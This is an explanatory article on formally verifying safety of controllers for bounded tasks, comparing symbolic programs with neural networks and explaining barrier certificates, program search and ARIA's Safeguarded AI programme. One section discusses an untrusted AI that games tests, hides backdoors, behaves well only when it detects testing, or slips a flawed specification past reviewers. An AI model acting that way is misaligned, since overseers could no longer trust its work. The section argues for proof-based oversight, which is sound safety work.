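# Symbolic programs or neural networks in verifiably safe special-purpose agents

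## Programs and networks as the products of automated research

A special-purpose agent acts by itself on one bounded task, such as steering a vehicle, running a drug pump or cooling a data centre. Its core is a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions. Engineers have long worked out such rules by hand. Software now searches for many of them, and AI systems that carry out research could produce far more.

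A policy can be programmatic or neural. A programmatic policy is code, often written in a small language designed for the task. A neural policy is a neural network, whose output depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights adjusted during training. Many designs combine the two. The choice matters most where a failure could injure someone, because developers then want a mathematical proof of safety as well as good test results. Programs are usually easier to prove safe, but networks often perform better and can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a program.

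### One task in both forms

An inverted pendulum is a weight on the end of a rod that falls over unless something keeps pushing it back. A Segway has to solve much the same problem. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, worked through the example in detail. Two numbers describe the state of the pendulum: its angle η from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. A hundred times a second the policy reads both and returns a third number, the push to apply. Their programmatic policy is one line long:

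P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.1, the policy returns −1.79. The minus sign means a push to the left, against a pendulum that is leaning right and moving further right. The push depends only on the lean and the speed, and grows with both.

The same group trained neural policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with a numerical reward. The network they describe for a stricter version of the task has two hidden layers, of 240 and 200 units. With two inputs and one output, it has 2 × 240 + 240 × 200 + 200 × 1 = 48,680 connection weights, and the units' offsets bring the total to about 49,000 parameters. Like the formula, the network turns two numbers into one, but nobody can tell from reading the weights which way it will push. Their method trains the network first, then searches for a program that imitates it.

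In the stricter version, any angle beyond 23° counts as a failure, and a single line was no longer enough. Zhu and colleagues obtained a program with three branches. Each branch is a linear formula like the one above, and a thirteen-term polynomial in η and ω determines whether it applies. The network on its own failed 60 times in 1,000 simulated runs.

### What a safety proof covers

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of what the agent must never do, or may do only with a bounded probability. For the original pendulum task, Zhu and colleagues defined a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. Every run starts with an angle between −20° and 20° and an angular velocity between −20° and 20° per second. A state is unsafe if the angle reaches 90° or the angular velocity reaches 90° per second, in either direction. The policy must keep the pendulum out of the unsafe set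 forever, from every possible starting state.

Nobody can tell from the policy alone whether −1.79 is a safe push, because that depends on how the pendulum responds. The response determines the next observation and so the next push. A safety proof therefore has to cover the closed loop formed by the policy and its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), explains that without a description of the environment, a verifier can establish only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that the push never exceeds some limit, but not that the pendulum stays up.

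That description, called the environment model, consists of the equations or transition rules that a proof uses in place of the real world. The pendulum's model is a differential equation for a given mass and rod length, with polynomials approximating the non-polynomial terms. Time advances in fixed steps of length t, so taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′ = s + f(s, a) × t, where f gives the state's rate of change.

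Simulation cannot test every run of this loop, because there are infinitely many starting states and a run never ends. A proof can cover every run by using a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the safety property. Here the certificate is a polynomial E(η, ω) of degree at most four. It is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. E therefore stays at or below zero throughout a run, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. Such a polynomial is called a barrier function. The states where it is zero or negative form an inductive invariant, a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no run can leave. Finding E requires a search over its coefficients, while checking a proposed E requires testing three inequalities.

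The software that does the testing is a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions: a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. It may also answer "unknown". Safety requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous agent. An incomplete verifier rejects some safe agents, which only wastes effort.

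These safety proofs apply only to the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physical motion. If a file containing a model of a bouncing ball is renamed from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer. The prover can establish whether the controllers work safely within the model, but no proof about the model can establish whether it suitably covers real behaviour. The ball model is inaccurate even for balls, because it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. Platzer's remedy is a monitor that compares the observed motion with the model while the system runs. A real ball would fail this check.

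Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the gap between the model and the real world. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and a hundred steps a second, the bound is 99.5% for fifty seconds of balancing but about 0.02% for a full day. The true probability may be far higher, since a wrong prediction need not cause a fall, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Modellers can recover some of the guarantee by allowing for error in the equations. Zhu and colleagues include a disturbance term of bounded size, and their proof holds for every disturbance within the bound.

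### Write the skill down, or certify the network

Two proposals address what automated research should deliver. In a November talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) argued against deploying the most powerful future networks at all. Developers would instead use the networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, have them write the results as formally verified software, and deploy that software. In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the code and a proof that the code meets it, and a small proof checker confirms the proof. The AI's success rates still vary widely by programming language. Tegmark gives the example of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer. The plan needs networks that can express their skills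 as code, and Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their skills this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro introduced the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and called it controversial themselves. They expected that powerful verified systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. In their view, an AI could write the program directly, or researchers could convert a trained network into code with interpretability tools, which work out how the network computes its answers.

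Much of that argument rests on the example of language models. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a specification for most of what it does. The pendulum network has 49,000 weights, two inputs and a two-line specification, so pessimism about verifying large language models only partly applies to it.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) kept neural networks as the product and proposed to certify them. It was the founding thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. General-purpose frontier models would do most of the labour, with some helping human experts write the environment model and the specification and others searching for proofs. A training process would then turn a general model into a network suited to verification.

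The thesis describes the end product as a special-purpose policy that performs well in typical situations and carries a safety guarantee over a finite horizon, which others can certify independently. Dalrymple also wanted a backup policy, weaker at the task but with stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations, for use when verification of the main policy fails. ARIA hoped for a learned controller of some significant complex system, at least in simulation, that would beat uncertified alternatives on both performance and resilience. Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidate applications.

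The two plans share a framework from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Dalrymple both helped write: an environment model, a safety specification and a verifier. The framework makes no assumption about how the AI was created, and the paper lists replacing networks with verified software as a complementary approach. The plans differ mostly in where Tegmark and Dalrymple expect the difficulty to lie. Tegmark's plan needs a capable AI to turn a skill into code, while Dalrymple's needs training to produce networks that verifiers can handle.

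In November 2025, ARIA called off the selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme, and by May 2026 it had moved the £18 million for that part into tools for modelling and verification. The money would have gone to a single non-profit, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities a dedicated team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have picked no team.

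The revised thesis adds another reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's new director, judged that a timely international agreement to deploy AI only behind such safeguards had become less likely. The programme therefore turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA dropped the work before choosing anyone to do it, so its decision is not evidence about whether neural policies can meet the standard. Neural policies also remain in scope. Ammann wants a modelling language that can express neural controllers, and tools that can store and check neural certificates, which are trained networks that serve as certificates. For a power grid, one of the thesis's examples, a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, but people could train a certificate and check it with far less effort than finding it took. The 2024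 arrangement of main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller also remains. The work ARIA now funds would be useful to developers of both verified code and certified networks.

### Readable, provable and safe

An agent can have any of three properties without the others: a person can read it, a machine can prove it safe, and it is safe in the world. People who argue for programs over networks often conflate them.

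A policy is readable if a person can tell from its text what it will do, and policies written as code are not always readable. The one-line pendulum program is easy to read. The three-branch version is doubtful, because anyone can follow the arithmetic but few people could say which states satisfy a condition that begins 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω + 3831η²ω². Platzer gives a more extreme example, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, whose policy would have run to about half a trillion cases if written out explicitly as a program.

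Being readable does not make a policy provably safe. All linear formulas for the pendulum are equally easy to read, yet Zhu and colleagues judged it difficult, if not impossible, to find a single one that is safe under the 23° limit.

Machines can also prove properties of systems that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their kind of guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable, and that people need to understand only the simple code that checks the proof, not the proof itself. This weakens the common argument that programs are preferable because people can read them. If the aim is a proof, readability is useful to the extent that it makes the proof easier to find. But someone who reads a policy may also notice that it does something foolish in a case that the specification's writers overlooked, which a proof against that specification would not reveal.

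Proved systems can still fail in use. A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs connected with lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs covered compression and decompression, and neither bug contradicted a theorem. One bug was in the module that opens archive files, which had no proofs. The module read a size from an untrusted file and requested that much memory without checking the number. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the underlying code whose correctness is assumed in every Lean proof.

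An agent may also be safe without a proof. Under the 90° limit, the pendulum network never needed correction in simulation, but Zhu and colleagues found the network verifiers of the time ineffective for proving a neural controller safe over a run of unlimited length.

### When nobody can vouch for the producer

Proof matters more when the agent's producer is less trusted. If a competent engineer wrote the controller, reading and testing will catch many honest mistakes. An AI research system might instead produce something that passes the tests without doing the job or, in the worst case, deliberately hide a fault. Testing is a poor defence against that. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a secret trigger is present. An attacker can make these backdoors cryptographically hard to detect. They also suggest that a system might recognise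 the test environment and behave well only there. Reading the code is also a poor defence once it is too long for anyone to get through.

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof on its content alone, so Tegmark and Omohundro say that a proof's validity does not depend on the alignment of the AI that wrote it, meaning whether that AI's aims match those of its makers. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to its input. An untrusted AI can therefore search for a proof, and a program short enough for a person to read can check it. Dalrymple adds in an interview that an AI in training has a harder time gaming a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every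 case and the tests cover only some.

People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the environment model. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specification and its surrounding assumptions. An AI that cannot fake a proof could still draft a flawed specification, or an environment model in which the dangerous situation never arises, and then supply a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with AI assistance. Dalrymple would have teams of people audit the environment models, and so requires a modelling language that people can understand. Specifications and environment models therefore have to be readable, even if the policy is not. Ammann believes that AI can speed up this work a great deal without anyone trusting it blindly, but concedes that how much it can help still depends on how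 aligned and reliable it is.

Someone also has to confirm that the proof is about the system that will run. Ammann counts this among the open problems when one organisation relies on another's verified work. For networks, this includes confirming that the proof covers the hardware's arithmetic, since Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about a network's idealised calculations may not hold when the same network runs on real hardware.

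## How a control program is found

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A network's weights are real numbers, and a slight change to one of them changes the behaviour slightly, so training software can compute which direction improves the score and move the weights that way. This method doesn't apply directly to programs, because choices such as whether to include an if-statement or which sensor to read have no intermediate options.

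The number of candidate programs also grows exponentially with their length. For example, a program for a simulated car with 29 sensors might use five if-statements to choose among six controllers, each of which reads one sensor. There are 29⁶ ways to assign sensors to the controllers, or nearly 600 million, not counting the choices of conditions and constants.

Scores are little help in searching for a control program, because a small edit to a driving program, for example, can turn a fast lap into a crash. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) tried searching for driving programs using only the race score. After twelve hours of computing, they had a program that could finish the easier of two tracks, but none that could finish the harder one.

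### A small language for driving

One remedy is to shrink the search space with a task language, a small programming language that a person designs to express only plausible solutions to the task. For example, Verma and colleagues expected that a car in the racing simulator TORCS could drive well by switching between PID controllers.

A PID controller holds a measured quantity near a target by adding up three terms, each multiplied by its own constant. The proportional term P is the current error, which is the target minus the latest reading. The integral term I is the sum of recent errors, here the last five, so a small error that persists has a growing effect. The derivative term D is the previous reading minus the latest one. It is negative when the reading is rising, which damps the response and prevents overshooting.

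In simplified notation, the task language is:

```
program    ::=  controller
             |  if condition then program else program
controller ::=  c1 × P + c2 × I + c3 × D
condition  ::=  c0 + c1 × sensor1 + ... + ck × sensork > 0
             |  condition and condition
             |  condition or condition
```

Each entry lists the forms that the item on the left can take, with a bar between alternatives. The search has to choose the structure, the sensors and the constants. It found this program for the accelerator:

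```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97 × (0.44 − RPM) + 0.01 × sum(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
else 3.97 × (0.40 − RPM) + 0.01 × sum(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line and RPM is the engine speed, both on the simulator's scales. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly centred and 0.40 otherwise. If the car is centred and the engine speed has held steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08, which presses the accelerator lightly. If the engine speed has instead just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the derivative term contributes −0.49 and the output is negative, so the program eases off the accelerator before the engine reaches its target speed.

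The programs' performance depended heavily on the choice of language. When Verma and colleagues removed the PID structure and searched a more general language, they found no program that could finish a lap on either track. When they kept PID control but banned if-statements, the resulting programs were nearly as fast as the full ones. Much of the driving skill therefore came from the people who chose PID control. Chaudhuri warns in the survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that an unnecessarily restrictive language can limit performance, and that designing the right one is not easy.

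### Imitating a neural teacher

Even within a small language, the race score is a poor guide. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to drive first, and then searched for a program that imitates it. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), runs as follows:

1. Train the network by reinforcement learning. Let it drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
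2. Generate program shapes from the task language, shorter ones first, with blanks for the constants.
3. Fill in the constants that bring each program's actions closest to the network's on the recorded readings. Race the best imitators and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program. Add the readings from that lap to the record, each paired with the action that the network would have taken.
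5. Generate programs with a similar structure to the current one, fit their constants in the same way, and keep the closest imitator. Repeat from step 4 until the reward stops improving.

It is easier to search for a program that imitates the network than for one that earns a high reward, because the program's action can be compared with the network's at every reading. The search minimises the sum of these differences over the whole record. Reward depends on thousands of consecutive actions, and one can't tell from a bad lap which of them were at fault.

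Step 4 matters because the network drives too well to head for a wall, so a record of its own laps contains no example of how to steer away from one. An imperfect imitator will eventually head for a wall. Without the added readings, the search again found no program that could finish either track. The idea comes from DAgger, an older imitation algorithm. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes NDPS simply as imitation learning through DAgger, but in NDPS the network only guides the search, and the program's own reward determines when the search stops.

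NDPS has trouble when the network drives in a way that no program in the language can reproduce. The closest imitator may then be a bad driver, even if the language contains a good one. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss of performance a distillation gap. Their method, PROPEL, narrows it by keeping the teacher close to what programs can express. The teacher is a sum:

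h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Here s is the state, π is the current program, f is a neural network and λ is a small constant. PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains f by gradient descent to learn a small correction to it. It then searches for a new program that imitates the old program plus its correction, discards the correction and starts again. In each round, the program search has to find only a modest improvement.

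The 2019 paper also proves that, over T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program in the language by at most an amount on the order of σ√(1/T + ε) + β, where ε measures the imitation error in each round, and σ and β measure the noise and bias in the gradient estimates. Imitation errors therefore don't accumulate from round to round. The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which roughly means that a search can't get stuck at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that it may be impossible to check this assumption for a given task, and that the guarantees can fail if it doesn't hold.

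In practice, PROPEL needed a good starting point. Verma and colleagues started it from a very simple hand-written PID controller, which drove slowly but never crashed. When they started it from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks. The accelerator program it found looks much like the one from NDPS, with engine-speed targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and a wider band around the centre line.

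### Distilling a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents another method, VIPER, which doesn't require a language designed for each task. It expresses every policy as a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-statements. Each if-statement compares one number in the state with a threshold, and every path ends in an action. Standard software can learn such trees from labelled examples. The drawback, as Verma points out, is that a tree can't include ready-made parts such as PID controllers, so the whole policy has to be built from threshold comparisons.

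Like NDPS, VIPER imitates a trained network and collects new states by running the imitator. Its contribution is to weight those states by how much a mistake would cost. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. A wrong push hardly matters while the pole is upright and still, but it can end the game when the pole is about to fall. Ordinary imitation counts both mistakes equally. VIPER gives each state the weight

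w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network controls the system from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst possible action. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, and adds them to the pool. It then draws a training set from the pool in proportion to the weights and fits a new tree. At the end it returns the best tree from all the rounds.

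The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. Smaller trees are quicker to verify. Bastani and colleagues verified trees for three tasks.

For Atari Pong, the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, while its teacher worked from screen images. Both scored the maximum of 21. Nobody had equations for the game's dynamics, so Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree always wins. They calculated how far each of five game states could shift before the tree's action might change, which took under three seconds per state. They then trained a network on the same seven numbers and ran Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time, on the same states. Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an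 hour.

The equations were known for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree and its teacher both scored the maximum of 250, averaged over 50 games. The aim was to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, provided that its vertical speed is above a minimum. If so, the same argument applies after each return, and the tree never loses. The proof failed at first. The verifier found that the paddle can oscillate and miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen.

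The tree had a perfect score over 50 games, but it could still lose from a position that those games had not revealed. The network handled this position correctly, so the fault was new to the tree, although nobody could rule out other faults in the network. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either repair, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

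For cart-pole, a tree with a single test and two actions matched the network's perfect score of 200. The safety proof is much weaker than the one for toy Pong. It covers only the first ten steps, from a narrow range of starting states, and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back upright after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because a perfect score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They then trained a new tree to imitate a classical controller computed from the equations of motion, instead of the network. This tree had three nodes and linear formulas at its ends. They proved it stable in a small region around the upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

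These tasks are small. On a simulated running robot, the tree earned almost as much reward as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) tested VIPER with trees at most six levels deep. In DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the trees averaged 0.55, compared with 0.97 for their teacher.

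### Gradient descent on softened programs

More recent methods do without a teacher. One of them, π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu, 2022), makes programs temporarily differentiable so that gradient descent can work on them. It trains a blend of all the program structures that the language allows, each with its own probability. A condition gives each branch a weight between 0 and 1, which changes smoothly with the state, instead of choosing one branch. Every probability and constant then has a gradient, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train them all together.

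π-PRL ends by keeping only the most probable program, and performance collapses if the discarded programs were contributing to the behaviour. Hu and colleagues measured this on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The blend of programs averaged a reward of 363, but the program extracted from it averaged −506, and further training raised that only to −224.

Their own method, DiPRL, makes the blend settle on one program while training is still under way. A program in its language is either a single action or a statement of the form "if condition then action else program". Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of the state variables is above zero. The only structural choice is therefore the depth of the chain, which Hu and colleagues capped at six. If p_d is the probability of depth d, the remaining uncertainty about the structure is the entropy

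H = −Σ p_d log p_d

which is zero when a single depth has all the probability. DiPRL subtracts a penalty from the reward when H is above a small target, and adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. A heavy penalty early in training could lock in a bad program before better ones had a chance to develop.

Low entropy limits the damage from extraction, because the discarded programs have a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−H). With H at 0.01, that is just under 1%. Extraction also replaces soft conditions with hard ones, and the bound doesn't cover that change. On the maze task, DiPRL's final programs averaged 220 over three runs, worse than the blend from π-PRL but far better than the programs extracted from that blend.

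For cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with one condition that earns the maximum score:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0 then left else right
```

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The angle has the largest coefficient. When the pole leans far enough to the right, the sum is negative and the cart moves right, back under the pole.

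DiPRL avoids the exponential growth in program structures largely because its language allows so few. Programs in it cannot use loops or refer to earlier observations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs such features.

### Search by language model

Large language models can write candidate programs in an ordinary language such as Python, so nobody has to design a language for the task. They have also learned from a great deal of published control code. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to evolve programs for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently on a pad. The program receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing.

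The search starts with ten programs written by the language model. Each program flies ten episodes in a simulator, and its score is the average reward. Code that fails to run gets the minimum score. The model then rewrites the best programs or combines parts of several, the new programs replace weaker ones, and the cycle repeats. The language model takes the place of random mutation in older evolutionary methods, and its edits are far more likely to make sense than random ones.

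Guo and colleagues compared different ways of prompting the model. One, taken from a system called FunSearch, lists programs from worse to better and has the model continue the trend, without information about why some programs did better. Another, from a system called EvoEngineer, adds statistics from the flights and descriptions of how the programs failed. If the prompt includes the fact that crashes follow fast descents near the ground, for example, the model can make the program brake earlier. With about 45 calls to the model in each case, the second approach's average reward was roughly seven times that of the first. The size of the advantage is uncertain because results varied widely across the five runs. The richer prompts also included hints about the task, so the failure descriptions may not account for all of the improvement.

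A longer search of about 200 calls produced a 59-line program whose main logic is easy to follow. It divides the descent into three phases by altitude. In the highest phase, it fires the main engine only if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 in the simulator's units. The limit drops to 0.5 in the middle phase and 0.2 near the ground.

Language models are less good at choosing such numbers. One wrong constant can make a program with the right structure score badly, and the search may then discard it. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing the structure from choosing the constants, much as NDPS did. The software replaces every number in the model's code with a blank. A simple optimiser then spends 100 rounds adjusting the values at random and keeping the changes that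 raise the simulated reward. The database stores each structure only once, so the model doesn't keep receiving the same program with different constants. Several populations of programs evolve separately, so the whole search is less likely to get stuck on one early success.

Tuning helped on all five of their tasks, and it helped most on the harder ones. The reward rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum, and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot. Their language model had only 7 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024. Both are far weaker than current models, so these experiments are better evidence about how to organise a search than about how good the resulting programs can be.

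It's less clear how well this works for unfamiliar tasks. Chaudhuri, writing before the models of 2026, judged that language models guide the search well when a program follows widely known patterns, but that generating entirely new structures remained a hard open problem. Lunar Lander is a standard exercise with many published solutions, so it hardly tests how well the search handles unfamiliar tasks.

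Dropping the task language doesn't remove the need for a proof either. Guo and colleagues say their evolved code can be formally verified, but they didn't verify it, and their best program missed the benchmark's success threshold in three out of ten episodes. Some methods therefore use the verifier during the search. In their pendulum work, Zhu and colleagues accept a program only once it has a proof, and they use failing cases to search for another program. Anderson and colleagues extended PROPEL in 2020 so that, according to Chaudhuri, every learning step preserves provable safety.

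## How a control program is proved safe

A run of unlimited length has no end to check, so a safety proof has to reduce the whole run to a single step. An inductive invariant makes this possible, because it contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no step leads out of it. Zhu and colleagues describe the invariant as the states where a barrier function E is zero or negative. E has to satisfy three inequalities:

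```
E(s) > 0             for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0             for every starting state s
E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0     for every step from s to s′
```

### A proof by hand

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, which the environment pushes away from zero:

x′ = x + 0.1(x + u)

If the policy does nothing (u = 0), x grows by 10% at every step. The program u = −3x pushes back, and the closed loop becomes x′ = x + 0.1(x − 3x) = 0.8x. Suppose that runs start with |x| ≤ 1 and that any state with |x| > 2 is unsafe. Then E(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier function. At an unsafe state x² is above 4, so E is above 3. At a starting state x² is at most 1, so E is at most 0. For the last condition,

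E(x′) − E(x) = (0.64x² − 1) − (x² − 1) = −0.36x²

which is never positive. That completes the proof, for infinitely many starting states and runs of any length.

The same algebra shows which programs of the form u = −kx are safe. Such a program gives x′ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x, so E changes by ((1.1 − 0.1k)² − 1)x² at each step. The change is zero or negative exactly when k is between 1 and 21. With a smaller k, the push is too weak to stop x from growing, and with a larger k, it is so strong that x lands further from zero on the other side. With no push, a run from x = 1 becomes unsafe at the eighth step.

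The third inequality is stronger than an invariant needs, because it means E cannot rise even from states outside the set. This makes the search easier, because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy all three inequalities also satisfies them, and solvers can search collections of this kind efficiently. A weighted average of two functions that meet the weaker requirement, that E(s′) ≤ 0 whenever E(s) ≤ 0, may not meet it.

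### A barrier for the pendulum

For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues used a one-line template, "return θ₁η + θ₂ω", so the search had to find only two constants. Both start at zero. The search runs the program and scores it at every state it reaches. The score falls as the squared difference between the program's action and the trained network's action grows, and an unsafe state incurs a large fixed penalty. The search then shifts the constants slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both versions, and moves the constants towards the version with the better score. This produced the program −12.05η − 5.87ω.

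The penalty makes a safe program more likely but doesn't prove that the program is safe. The proof requires a barrier, which the software builds from another template, a polynomial containing every product of powers of η and ω up to total degree four. This polynomial has 15 terms, each with an unknown coefficient. Because the program is linear and the pendulum's model is a polynomial, all three conditions become inequalities between polynomials. A solver has to find 15 coefficients that make these inequalities hold at every relevant state.

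The solver does this by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. In the one-variable example, E(x) − E(x′) = 0.36x² = (0.6x)², so E never rises. If a condition applies only to some states, the solver can also use the inequality that defines those states. For the unsafe states, which satisfy x² − 4 > 0, it can write E(x) = (x² − 4) + 3, which is positive there. Such a decomposition may be hard to find, but anyone can check it by multiplying it out.

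The solver found a barrier for the pendulum program under the 90° limit. Its invariant is much smaller than the region the specification allows. Zhu and colleagues presume that runs can end in a fall even from some excluded states that may look harmless.

### The counterexample-guided loop

Sometimes the solver finds no barrier. This doesn't supply a run that fails, because a barrier might exist outside the template. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a different kind of counterexample, a starting state that no proof covers yet. Their counterexample-guided synthesis works as follows:

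1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers, and draw a box around it, at first large enough to take in the whole starting region.
2. Find a linear law that imitates the network on runs from that box.
3. Search for a barrier for this law. If there is none, halve the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. If there is one, store the law together with its invariant. Stop if the stored invariants cover every starting state, and otherwise return to step 1.

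The worked example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The position x changes at the rate y, and the velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where a is the policy's action. Runs start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is above 5 or below −5.

The loop first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36). After shrinking the box, it found the law 0.39x − 1.41y and a barrier E₁. This barrier doesn't cover the starting state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. The loop took that state as its next counterexample and found a second law, 0.88x − 2.34y, with a barrier E₂ that is about −164 there. Together the two invariants cover every start, and the result is a program:

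```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.88x − 2.34y
else abort

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y
     + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680
E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³
     + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619
```

Substituting the corners of the starting region into the two polynomials shows how they divide the work:

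| Corner (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 | first |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | first |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 | second |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 | second |

The switching is safe because each law keeps the oscillator inside its own invariant. A run under the second law may enter the first invariant, where the first law takes over and keeps the oscillator there. Either way, the run stays inside the union of the two invariants and never reaches the abort line.

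The first law is safe from every start, although Zhu and colleagues write that neither law is safe by itself. Their loop showed only that neither barrier covers every start. The oscillator's equations, the first law and the two regions all stay the same if the signs of x and y are both reversed, so E₁(−x, −y) is also a barrier for the first law. It covers the right half of the starting region, which E₁ misses. A second barrier for the first law would therefore have worked as well as a second law.

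The loop can also run forever, because the boxes can keep shrinking. But it finished on all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried, which had between 2 and 18 variables. Eleven needed only one linear law, and none needed more than four. The pendulum with the 23° limit needed three and took about 18 minutes on a desktop computer.

### Why short branching programs suit a solver

In the Duffing program, each branch has its own barrier, so the verifier can check the branches separately, regardless of the order in which a run visits them. Within a branch, the action is a linear formula, so the next state remains a polynomial function of the current one. If the pendulum's network replaced the program, the next state would also depend on 440 hidden units.

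A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers and searches for values that make it true. To prove a condition, one uses the solver to search for a state that violates it. If the solver proves that none exists, the condition holds. Zhu and colleagues use the SMT solver Z3 to check that the stored invariants cover every starting state.

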